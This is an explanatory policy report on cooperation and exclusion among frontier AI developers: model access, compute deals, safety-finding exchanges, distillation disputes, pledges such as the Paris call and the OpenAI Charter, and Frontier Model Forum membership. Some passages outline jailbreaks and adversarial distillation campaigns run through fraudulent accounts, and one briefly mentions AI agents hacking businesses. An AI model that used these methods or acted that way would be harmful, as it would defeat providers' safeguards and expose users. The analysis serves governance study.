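# Which AI developers cooperate with which: rules for sharing models, compute and safety findings, and for excluding a developer

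## What AI developers share, and what an exclusion rule is

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Only a handful of companies qualify, and they compete for the same customers and chips. They also deal with one another often. For example, one rents a data centre from another, or warns its competitors about a weakness it has found in its own system. These dealings can stop if a developer refuses to sell, a group turns an applicant away, or a government forbids the trade. An exclusion rule denies a developer a shared benefit of this kind for a stated reason.

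Seven American developers matter most here. OpenAI makes the GPT models, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. Meta (the owner of Facebook), Amazon and Microsoft also build their own models. Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent data-centre capacity to other developers as well. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok. His rocket company SpaceX bought it early in 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026), and IDC (2026), a market-research firm, calls the combined business SpaceXAI. The leading Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the three US security agencies accuse these six companies of copying American models.

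### Models, compute and safety findings

A developer can share a model in several ways. Most customers pay to use it on the developer's own servers, where they send prompts and get back answers but never receive the model itself. Business customers usually connect through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests automatically. Cloud companies and resellers offer the same access. A developer can instead publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download the model, run it and train it further. Alibaba has done this with many of its Qwen models. Developers sometimes also give outside testers early access so they can probe a model before the public can use it.

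A developer can close an account within minutes, but it cannot recall model weights from everyone who has copied them, so a later exclusion applies only to versions it has not yet released.

Developers either rent or buy compute, the chips and data-centre capacity they use to train and run models. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. xAI kept Colossus 2 for itself. Anthropic was short of compute. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that it had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of eightyfold in the first quarter, and customers were complaining about usage limits. Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity* notes that Anthropic also gets capacity through Amazon,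 Google and Microsoft, so at least four of its suppliers sell competing models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reported that the parties did not disclose the deal's terms at signing, so outsiders could not tell then on what grounds SpaceX might end it. A company that buys chips outright is safer because it depends on the seller only for further orders and support.

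Safety findings are results about a model's flaws, dangerous capabilities, misuse or incidents, and about the defences against them. A developer can publish a finding, share it privately, or produce it with another developer. Anthropic used the first two methods in February 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it publicly accused three Chinese companies of harvesting Claude's answers. It also privately sent other developers, cloud providers and authorities technical indicators, which are traces that might help them recognise the same activity.

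Private notice makes the most sense where a finding would help an attacker as much as a defender, as when its working details show how to break a cryptographic system. In December 2026 the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, said that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptographic systems in current use, according to Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026).

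Joint testing is rarer. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, describes a plan for a legally binding contract under which OpenAI and Anthropic would each get API access to the other's commercial models, search them for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour, and keep none of the data. It is unclear whether the contract exists, since the original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, describes only a deal that the two companies had neared.

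Economists call a good "rival" when one person's use of it leaves less for everyone else, and safety findings are not rival. If a developer tells five others about a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, all five can repair their models without taking anything from the first. Excluding a sixth developer therefore frees up nothing for the others, and it leaves that developer's users exposed to a known flaw. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members exchange findings in private, lists fear of regulatory penalties, legal liability and losing ground to competitors as reasons developers are reluctant to share.

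Compute is a rival good, so while Anthropic occupies Colossus 1, nobody else can train a model there. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell why a supplier turned a developer away. A supplier that wants to exclude a developer can say it has no spare capacity, and in a shortage this will often be true.

Model access falls between the two. Each additional customer uses some computing time, but the developer can serve millions of customers with the same model. The developer worries about what a customer can do with the answers.

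### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. A developer sends questions to a strong model, the "teacher", and keeps the good answers. It then trains a weaker or smaller model, the "student", to answer in the same way. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights.

The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation of November 2026, gives a small example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers save by paying for a difficult answer once and training on it as often as they like.

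Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones for customers, and the US agencies call the method legitimate and useful in their advisory. It becomes adversarial distillation when it breaks the provider's terms. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without its permission. The campaigns Anthropic described involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed the campaigns itself, using network addresses and account data, and says industry partners corroborated the attribution in some cases.

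Sources disagree about how much of a model a competitor can copy through distillation. The Straits Times reports that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. These sources are unnamed, and the report gives no measurements to support their judgments. If a buyer can copy even part of a model's capabilities, the provider has a reason to sell to a hospital but not to a rival. That reason does not apply to sharing safety findings.

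### Who can enforce a rule

Rules about sharing and exclusion come from pledges, from the membership rules of a group, from contracts and from state law.

A pledge is a public promise that no other party can enforce as a contract. A recent example is the Paris call of November 2026, whose text appears in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Six governments and ten AI companies backed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies promised to permit some independent testing of their models, to give early warnings and to shut systems down when things go wrong. Google and Meta had not signed, and BetaKit could not yet say how anyone would enforce the commitments. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign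 Macron’s Paris Call*. The complaint is fair as far as other developers are concerned. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, but if OpenAI had an incident and warned nobody, Anthropic could object in public but could not sue for breach of contract under the pledge.

Some pledges require even less. The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III launched in December 2026 with executives of several developers present, state that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles were not designed to shape a future regulatory system.

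A membership rule binds the firms that have joined a group, and the group enforces it. Its strongest sanction is to withhold whatever it supplies to members. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch such a group, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hope to do so by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* relays that it would support outside testing before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents and set qualifications for auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says it is modelled on FINRA, the body that polices American brokerage firms. US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, but the AI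 companies now plan to start without government oversight, after their hopes of a federal partnership stalled. A developer that disliked a ruling could therefore leave, unless customers, insurers or a statute came to require membership.

Either party to a contract can sue over a breach, but a seller of model access seldom needs to, because it can close the customer's account. This works well against a well-known customer and much less well against one that hides its identity. Anthropic found resellers that ran large networks of accounts and opened a new account whenever it banned one. A single network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time. A developer that buys access through such a reseller may never have agreed to the provider's terms, which makes it harder to sue that developer for breach of contract.

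State law applies even to companies that have made no agreement, and public authorities enforce it. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and on 16 November 2026 it said that it would tighten the restrictions. A rule that starts in providers' terms can also gain the backing of the state. Distillation is not illegal, according to The Straits Times, so the existing bans on it rest on the providers' terms. In July 2026, however, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that where Chinese firms' covert distillation amounts to theft of intellectual property, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The Entity List is the US government's register of foreign parties to which exporters may not ship controlled goods without a licence. If the US carried out this threat, a company that had broken a rival's terms of service could lose its supply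 of American chips, which would harm it far more than having its account closed.

### The five parts of an exclusion rule

An exclusion rule, whatever its source, has five parts: the benefit it withholds, the ground for withholding it, the person or body that decides, the penalty, and the terms of return. The benefit might be warnings about new vulnerabilities, and the penalty is how much of that benefit the developer loses and for how long.

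An invented clause for a group of developers shows all five in two sentences:

> If two-thirds of the board vote that a member trained a model on another member's outputs without permission, that member loses the group's vulnerability notices for at least six months. The notices then resume once an outside auditor confirms that the member has deleted the model.

Anthropic, for example, does not currently offer commercial access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, citing national security.

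| Part | The invented clause | The rule that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit withheld | The group's vulnerability notices | Commercial access to Claude |
| Ground | Training on a fellow member's outputs without permission | Being in China, or being a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere |
| Who decides | Two-thirds of the board | Anthropic alone |
| Penalty | No notices for six months | No commercial access, with no end date |
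| Terms of return | Six months, plus an auditor's confirmation | None in the announcement |

The last row has an empty place because Anthropic's announcement does not specify what a company under its rule would have to change to become a customer. The invented clause is better on that point, but it does not specify who pays for the auditor or whether the accused member's own director may vote. It also does not cover a second model that the member has trained on the first one's outputs, so a member could delete the original and keep most of what it had gained.

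### Conduct and status

The grounds in the table are either conduct or status. The invented clause is based on conduct, which means something a developer did or, in other rules, failed to do. Anthropic's regional rule is based on status, which means a fact about the company, such as its nationality or owner. In August 2026, after SpaceX had bought the coding company Cursor, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to OpenAI's models, also because of its ownership.

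A conduct rule can deter developers because they can avoid exclusion by changing their behaviour. But someone must prove the conduct, and distillation is laborious to prove. Anthropic gives a sample prompt that any customer might send, asking the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. The prompt becomes suspicious only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times, across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill. Distinguishing heavy use from extraction takes judgment, and the developers accused of extraction seem to find the line unclear too. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Chinese companies have asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models stops and organised collection starts.

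A company's status is usually easier to establish than its conduct. A share register or a certificate of incorporation may be enough, and the provider can refuse the customer before any harm occurs. But a status rule doesn't closely track which companies are dangerous. Anthropic's regional rule excludes a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary that has never distilled anything, while an American start-up that means to distil Claude can open an account and keep it until someone notices. A status rule also gives an excluded company no reason to behave well, since good behaviour will not get it in, and gives it a reason to hide its status. By Anthropic's account, the three companies it accused broke both kinds of rule by using intermediaries to get round the regional ban and then training on what they obtained.

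## Reading a pledge for what it obliges developers to share

Since 2018 AI developers have made a series of public promises about safety, and most of these mention sharing or cooperation somewhere. A developer that hopes to hold a competitor to such a promise has to work out what the competitor actually agreed to do. Five questions help:

1. Who signed?
2. What must a signatory share: safety findings, model access, compute, or only a description of its own procedures?
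3. Who receives it?
4. What condition must hold before the duty applies, and who judges whether it holds?
5. What happens to a signatory that breaks the promise?

Even the list of signatories may need checking. The Dutch government's copy of the Paris call, on Government.nl, lists nine governments and nine companies. The Canadian prime minister's office counted six governments, ten companies and four civil-society groups, according to the Turkish news outlet Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026). New signatories can still join, which may be why the Dutch list also includes Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Later signing doesn't explain why the developer Sakana AI is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one. Anyone who wanted to hold Sakana AI to the pledge would first have to confirm that it signed.

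What a pledge obliges a developer to do depends most on its verbs. If a company promises to report an incident within five days, outsiders can later check whether it did. A company that promises to "work toward" sharing can fulfil that promise by attending a meeting about it, and one that "recognises the value" of sharing has not promised to do anything. Phrases such as "as appropriate" let the signatory decide when the duty applies.

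### OpenAI's promise to assist a competitor

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it was still a small nonprofit laboratory. The Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. OpenAI defines AGI there as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

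OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. A developer with a rival close behind has a reason to cut its testing short, but it can slow down if the rival stops competing and helps instead.

OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but it suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It did not specify who would estimate that chance. The trigger also doesn't show whether the other project is likely to get there first, which is a condition of the pledge. Suppose OpenAI has a 70% chance of building AGI within two years and a competitor has a 60% chance. The competitor meets the trigger, but OpenAI is more likely to succeed and could reasonably carry on. If four developers each have a 60% chance, OpenAI cannot tell from the trigger which one to assist.

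One fix is to read the trigger as a better-than-even chance of being first, which only one developer can have. But in a close race, perhaps no developer has it. If three developers have chances of 40%, 35% and 25% of finishing first, none reaches 50%. Developers also have the strongest reason to cut corners in a close race, so on this reading OpenAI's promise would not apply when it was most needed.

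The qualifying words are no easier to apply. OpenAI does not explain whose values a "value-aligned" project must share, or whether a project is "safety-conscious" if it publishes a safety policy, spends heavily on safety research, or has once delayed a product. "Assisting" could mean lending staff, sharing research, supplying compute or giving access to model weights. "Stop competing" could mean ending a training run or closing a business.

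The OpenAI Charter contains a rudimentary exclusion rule, because it lets OpenAI withhold its assistance from a project that OpenAI judges to lack the right values or enough care about safety. OpenAI would be judging a competitor, and a favourable verdict would require it to give up its own place in the race. The Charter includes a general promise to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders, but it does not provide for an outside judge.

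Nobody in 2018 could have known what a leading AGI project would look like or what help it would want, and a case-by-case agreement could settle most of these points. Such an agreement might also be a contract that the competitor could enforce, but until OpenAI signs one, the competitor has only the pledge to rely on.

It is also unclear how seriously OpenAI still takes the promise. *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive (Altman, 2026), lists five principles set out in April 2026: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It does not mention the Charter or repeat the promise to stop competing and assist. It also omits the Charter's definition of AGI, its statement that OpenAI's primary duty is to humanity, and its commitment to get safety research adopted across the AI community.

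The nearest passage is Altman's prediction that there will be periods when OpenAI needs to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before continuing its work. This is broader than the Charter in one respect, because he does not require the other efforts to be value-aligned or ahead of OpenAI. But OpenAI would collaborate and later resume its own work, whereas under the Charter it would stop competing.

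OpenAI has not clearly repealed the Charter. The assist clause survived the company's 2025 restructuring, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed on conditions meant to protect its mission, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. That month, OpenAI (2026) also published a policy agenda that described its work as guided by Altman's five principles. Altman promised in his post to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but he did not say whether the new principles replace the old ones. The Charter is best read as a promise that OpenAI has not withdrawn but has shown no sign of planning to act on, so a competitor should not count on it.

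### What developers promise to tell one another, the public and governments

The later pledges are mostly about safety findings, and they are weakest on what developers owe one another. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to "work toward" sharing information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, and to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. The second promise is specific enough that a company would clearly break it by not belonging to such a forum. Within days four of the seven had announced the Frontier Model Forum, whose members now exchange findings under a separate agreement. The White House commitments do not specify what a company has to tell the others once it has joined.

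At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies again promised to work toward information sharing, but this time they did not say what they would share or with whom. Their more specific promises were about their own models. According to The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network*, they would assess these models for potential harms, set thresholds at which the harms become intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate the risks. They would also publish their safety frameworks and give fuller details to "trusted actors" such as their home governments. A developer could keep all these promises without warning a competitor about a flaw.

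Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) comes closer to describing a useful exchange between developers. It covers serious cyber incidents, incidents in which a developer loses control of an AI system, and early signs of serious harm. However, the signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing such information and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. This is strangely tentative, because they also agree that immediate results on incident reporting are urgent.

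Developers "commit" in Paris to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and their shutdown promise extends to training and internal use. The disclosures have no deadline or named recipient. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and to create a public repository that could hold testing protocols and stress-test results. This obliges them to share safety findings, but each signatory can decide which findings are sensitive and will probably withhold the ones that competitors most need, such as the working details of a new jailbreak.

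In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The coordination step is still a proposal, so it doesn't bind any developer yet. Developers that adopted it would need a way to check one another's pace. They might have to disclose training plans or compute use, directly or through an intermediary, and competition law may limit what they can agree to.

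Developers have made their firmest promises to a regulator. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) applies to the most capable models, which pose what EU law calls "systemic risk". Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model. They also report serious incidents to it by fixed deadlines, such as two days after learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five days after learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights. They have no matching duty to tell other developers about a theft, even if the thieves are likely to try the same method on them.

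The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 involves still less sharing. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the 308-word text with President Trump. Under the accord, which sets no deadlines, each company "should" monitor its models' capabilities, empower an internal team to verify its controls, submit to an external auditor and give a board committee oversight of the process. The auditor would presumably have to see confidential material, but the other signatories would see nothing.

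| Text | Developers that signed | What they would share | With whom | Condition | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter (2018) | OpenAI | Assistance of an unspecified kind | A value-aligned, safety-conscious project | The project comes close to AGI before OpenAI | Nothing stated |
| White House commitments (2023) | Seven at first, including Google, Meta and OpenAI | Information on dangerous capabilities and attacks on safeguards | Companies and governments | Signatories need only "work toward" sharing | Nothing stated |
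| Seoul commitments (2024) | Sixteen at first, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI | Safety frameworks, with fuller details for some | The public; "trusted actors" for the details | Exceptions for added risk and for sensitive commercial information | Nothing stated |
| EU code, safety chapter (2025) | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and others, but not Meta | Model reports and serious incidents | The AI Office | The model poses systemic risk | Possible fines under the EU's AI Act |
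| Amodei's coordination step (2026) | None | Not settled | Other developers, perhaps through an intermediary | Developers first agree to coordinate | Not settled |
| White House Accord (2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI | Whatever an audit requires | An external auditor | None stated | Nothing stated |
| Paris call (2026) | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and others | Non-sensitive evaluation findings | The public | The signatory judges what is sensitive | Nothing stated |

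None of these texts states grounds for removing a signatory or promises a competitor compute or model access. OpenAI's "assisting" could include both, but OpenAI has never committed to either. Signatories of the EU code recognise the advantages of sharing infrastructure for evaluating models, which could include some compute, but they don't promise to share it. They must give independent evaluators access to their models, and developers that signed the Paris call agreed to support independent evaluation where appropriate. Such promises may allow an evaluator to test a model, but a competitor that wants to build a product on it still needs a commercial contract.

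### What a signatory could lose

The removal clauses are missing because most pledges give a developer nothing that the group could take away by excluding it.

The Seoul commitments are a good example of this. One of the sixteen original signatories was Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, which US security agencies accuse, along with five other developers, of copying American models. If the other fifteen signatories believed the accusation and removed Z.AI from the list, it would keep its models, chips and customers, and could still read every safety framework the others publish. It would also be released from its own promises, including the promise to assess its models for severe risks.

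The same is true of anything that signatories share with the public. Google and Meta did not sign, but they will be able to use the Paris repository as freely as OpenAI can. That openness is probably good for safety, but it means the repository can't serve as a reward for signing.

The EU code gives its signatories a benefit they could lose. The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of the most capable models, and the Commission accepts adherence to the code as a way of showing that a developer meets them. A developer outside the code has to show this by other means, which takes work and leaves it less sure of the result. But the Commission controls this benefit, so a group of rival developers could not take it away. A developer that left the code would also still owe the duties in the Act, with fines of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Exclusion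 from the Seoul list, by contrast, would release a developer from the underlying obligations.

Still, the code has no removal clause either, so the lack of a benefit cannot be the only reason. Another likely reason is that organisers want many signatories. A removal clause would give hesitant companies another reason not to sign, and it would require organisers to decide who investigates an accusation and who votes on it.

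The signatories of the White House Accord suggest that its measures may eventually make sense as law. If Congress agreed, companies that already ran such controls would have a head start over smaller developers. This advantage comes from having the staff, auditors and committees, so Meta would keep it even if the other companies removed its name from the accord.

Signatories could change this by agreeing to share something valuable only with one another. The cooperation mechanism they are considering in Paris might do so if it carried confidential warnings about new attacks. A signatory that concealed its own incidents could then lose access to the warnings, though its users would bear much of the harm.

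### Reputation and consumer law

A pledge might still restrain developers without any threat of exclusion. A company that signs one gains some trust from customers, governments and recruits, and may lose more than it gained if it publicly breaks its word. BetaKit notes that AI agents have already tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully, so customers have reason to care about a company's safety record.

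Outsiders can hold a developer to a pledge only if they notice when it is broken. They can see whether a developer has published a safety framework, but usually not whether it could shut down a model that only its own staff use, or whether it learned of an attack in March and told no one until June. Vague wording makes a breach harder to prove, because a company accused of failing to "work toward" sharing can always point to some meeting or working group.

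Altman's principles offer a small test of what publicity can do. The press noticed the change, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found the new text more personal, more conciliatory and more political than the Charter. Five weeks later OpenAI was still presenting the same five principles, without the promise to assist a competitor. This suggests that a developer can let an inconvenient pledge fade without much trouble, but the evidence is weak, because leaving a promise out of a new document does not break it and few customers would choose a chatbot on that basis.

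Reputational damage also falls hardest on companies that made a pledge. If OpenAI fails to publish its evaluation findings, critics can quote the Paris call against it, which they can't do to Google or Meta. A company that expects severe criticism for breaking a pledge may keep it, but may also ask for softer verbs or decline to sign. Nobody sets the size of a reputational penalty or decides when it ends, so a developer that has corrected its conduct has no sure way to clear its name.

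Consumer-protection law can give a public promise some legal force. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has done so when companies broke their own published privacy policies. It generally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, reportedly over how they contained and disclosed incidents involving AI agents.

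Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, breaking a code of conduct that a company has undertaken to follow can count as misleading consumers. This applies only if the commitment is firm and verifiable rather than aspirational, the company has told customers that it is bound by the code, and the breach is likely to affect a consumer's decision.

Most of the promises in the table would fail that test. OpenAI says only what a "typical" triggering condition "might be", and the Paris signatories merely recognise the value of warning one another. The Paris commitment on shutdown mechanisms is more likely to pass. If a developer advertised its models as safe because it had signed the Paris call, but had no means of shutting them down, a regulator could point to a definite promise and a fact that can be checked.

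A promise to share findings with competitors is harder to enforce in this way, even if the wording is firm. If a developer promises to tell its rivals about every serious jailbreak within a week and then tells them nothing, the rivals and their users are left exposed. But the developer's own customers may have bought the product they expected, so a regulator would struggle to show that the broken promise affected their choice.

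## Setting the conditions for entry to a group that shares safety findings

A group that exchanges confidential safety findings can punish a member by withholding them, a sanction that the organisers of a public pledge lack. It also has to choose its members carefully, because each new member can use the shared findings to protect more users but is also another company from which the details of an unfixed jailbreak might leak.

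The main group of this kind is the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 and announced it jointly (Google, *Frontier Model Forum*). Amazon and Meta joined later. Members fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees it (Frontier Model Forum, *Our mission*), so a developer that applies is asking its competitors to admit it.

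### What an applicant has to show

The four founders of the Frontier Model Forum set three conditions for membership in 2023. A member had to develop and deploy frontier models, demonstrate a strong commitment to their safety, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work. The first condition was badly drafted because the founders defined frontier models as ones that exceed the capabilities "currently present in the most advanced existing models". Under a literal reading, a model would lose its status as soon as a better one appeared, and the four founders could not all have qualified at once.

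The Forum now uses a looser test for membership, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. In December 2026, for example, a model qualifies if it outperforms every model already in wide use in December 2025. Several developers can pass at the same time, including one a few months behind the leader.

Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* also breaks the other two conditions into more specific ones.

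| Condition | What the Forum requires | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Evidence of the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale | Benchmark scores, though the Forum names no benchmarks |
| Acknowledgement of risk | A public statement that frontier models pose public-safety and societal risks, and published guidelines for evaluating and reducing them | Whether the documents exist and what they cover |
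| Safety review | Evidence of reviews throughout a model's life that may delay or suspend its deployment | Very little, unless a delay becomes public |
| Outside research | Evidence of support for third-party evaluations and for independent studies of societal impact | Published evaluations and grants, but not the requests a developer refused |
| Contribution | Participation in the Forum's activities, and funding for at least three years | Very little, since the payments and most of the activities are private |

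In 2023 a member had to develop and deploy frontier models, but the capability condition now requires the means to develop or deploy them, which helps cloud companies. Amazon sells access to Claude alongside its own models, so it could arguably qualify through Anthropic's work even if its own models fell behind. A rich newcomer could also claim to have the expertise and resources before releasing anything. The Forum could reject either argument, because its general description of the members it wants still refers to an ability to develop and deploy.

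The acknowledgement of risk is the easiest condition for an outsider to check, but it proves the least. Any company can publish a statement and guidelines within weeks, and the Forum does not specify how demanding the guidelines must be.

The safety review would reveal much more about a developer, but it is hard to verify. If a developer has never delayed a release, its reviewers may have found nothing serious, or its managers may overrule them every time. A public delay is also ambiguous, because a company can blame safety when a product wasn't ready. The best evidence would be the internal record of a review that stopped a launch, but an applicant would be reluctant to show a board of competitors a record that might reveal what it plans to sell next. An independent auditor could read the record instead and tell the board only whether the reviewers had the power to stop a release and had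 ever used it.

The Forum sets no minimum for how much outside research a developer must support. A developer might give evaluators early access to every model, or pay for a single university study, and describe either as support. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum's executive director told Congress that the Forum itself had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations, so a member could perhaps meet part of this condition just by paying its fees.

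The funding requirement discourages a developer from joining briefly to collect the others' findings. It may also keep out a small company that can't predict its budget for three years. The Forum's published conditions don't include the size of the fee.

The Forum's published conditions don't provide for expulsion. A member that had done nothing wrong but had released no competitive model for two years might no longer meet the capability condition, because the 12-month comparison would by then include newer models. It could still argue that it had the expertise and resources to build a competitive model. The conditions don't settle whether that member would have to leave, whether it would get a warning first, or whether it would still owe the rest of its three years of funding. The Forum's internal governance documents may answer these questions, but an applicant reading the public conditions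 cannot tell how it might lose its place.

### What members exchange

In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information, after a year's work with their experts and lawyers. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as a jailbreak or a way to corrupt its training data.
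- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including information about who is responsible and technical traces of their activity.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Only member firms can take part in the agreement. It has the narrow purpose of managing serious risks to national security and public safety, especially from advanced cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A member that found its chatbot giving bad financial advice would probably have nothing to report under the agreement.

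Sharing is also voluntary, and the text of the agreement is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a member may use a finding it receives to improve a product, what happens to a member that leaks one, or whether a company that never contributes still receives everything the others send. If non-contributors do receive everything, each member has a reason to stay quiet about its own flaws and learn from everyone else's. Meserole calls the document a "side agreement", which suggests that the Forum could suspend a company from the exchange without ending its membership, but no public rule provides for this.

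By February 2026, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the exchange to prepare guidance and test data on "dual-use prompts", questions that a legitimate researcher and an attacker might both ask. The Forum does not say how many findings were shared or which companies supplied them. This is good evidence that the exchange works, but it doesn't show whether all six companies contribute or whether members learned of any flaw through it before attackers used it.

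The Frontier Model Forum keeps its information sharing separate from reports that the law requires. In slides for a May 2026 workshop, it described information sharing as a continuing exchange among many parties, and incident reporting as a formal notice that usually goes from a company to an authority. It warned against designing an exchange that triggers reporting duties by accident. If warning a competitor might trigger such a duty, a developer would probably ask its lawyers first, which would delay the warning. But keeping the two separate means that a regulator may learn of a serious flaw after six competing companies already know about it.

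A developer might not have to join the Forum to receive its findings. In the February update, the Forum said it intended to pilot voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. This would let it warn a developer whose users were exposed to a flaw without giving that developer a board seat. The Forum would still need a rule for choosing which non-members to share with, and it hasn't published one.

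### Trading signs of distillation

By April 2026, Forum members OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also sharing information through it to detect adversarial distillation, a way of copying AI models, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it took part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

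The exchange is useful because a distiller that loses its accounts with one developer can open new ones with another. If Anthropic traces a campaign to a group of network addresses and sends the addresses to OpenAI and Google, those companies can search their own records for them and close any accounts they find.

The Frontier Model Forum defends this kind of work on safety grounds. Its *Issue Brief* (2026), published on the day Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of harvesting Claude's answers, warned that distillation can copy a model's core capabilities without its safeguards. Meserole told Congress that foreign rivals could use distillation to speed up their own AI development, and that attackers linked to their governments could use the results against the United States. Meserole also said that if a rival published the weights of a distilled model, criminals anywhere could use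 its abilities without safeguards.

US developers also have a commercial reason to stop distillation, because they worry that imitations will undercut their prices and take their customers. An anonymous source told Bloomberg that US officials estimate distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in annual profit. The source did not explain how the officials arrived at that figure.

Two hypothetical cases help separate the motives. In one, a Chinese developer distils Claude, adds safeguards as strict as Anthropic's and keeps the weights private. Meserole's worry about state-linked attackers remains, but his worry about criminals mostly disappears. The developer has still broken Anthropic's terms and can undercut its prices, so Anthropic would presumably report it. In the other, an American company trains a powerful model from scratch and publishes the weights with no safeguards.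 Its model could be at least as dangerous as a distilled one, but there would be no distillation to report.

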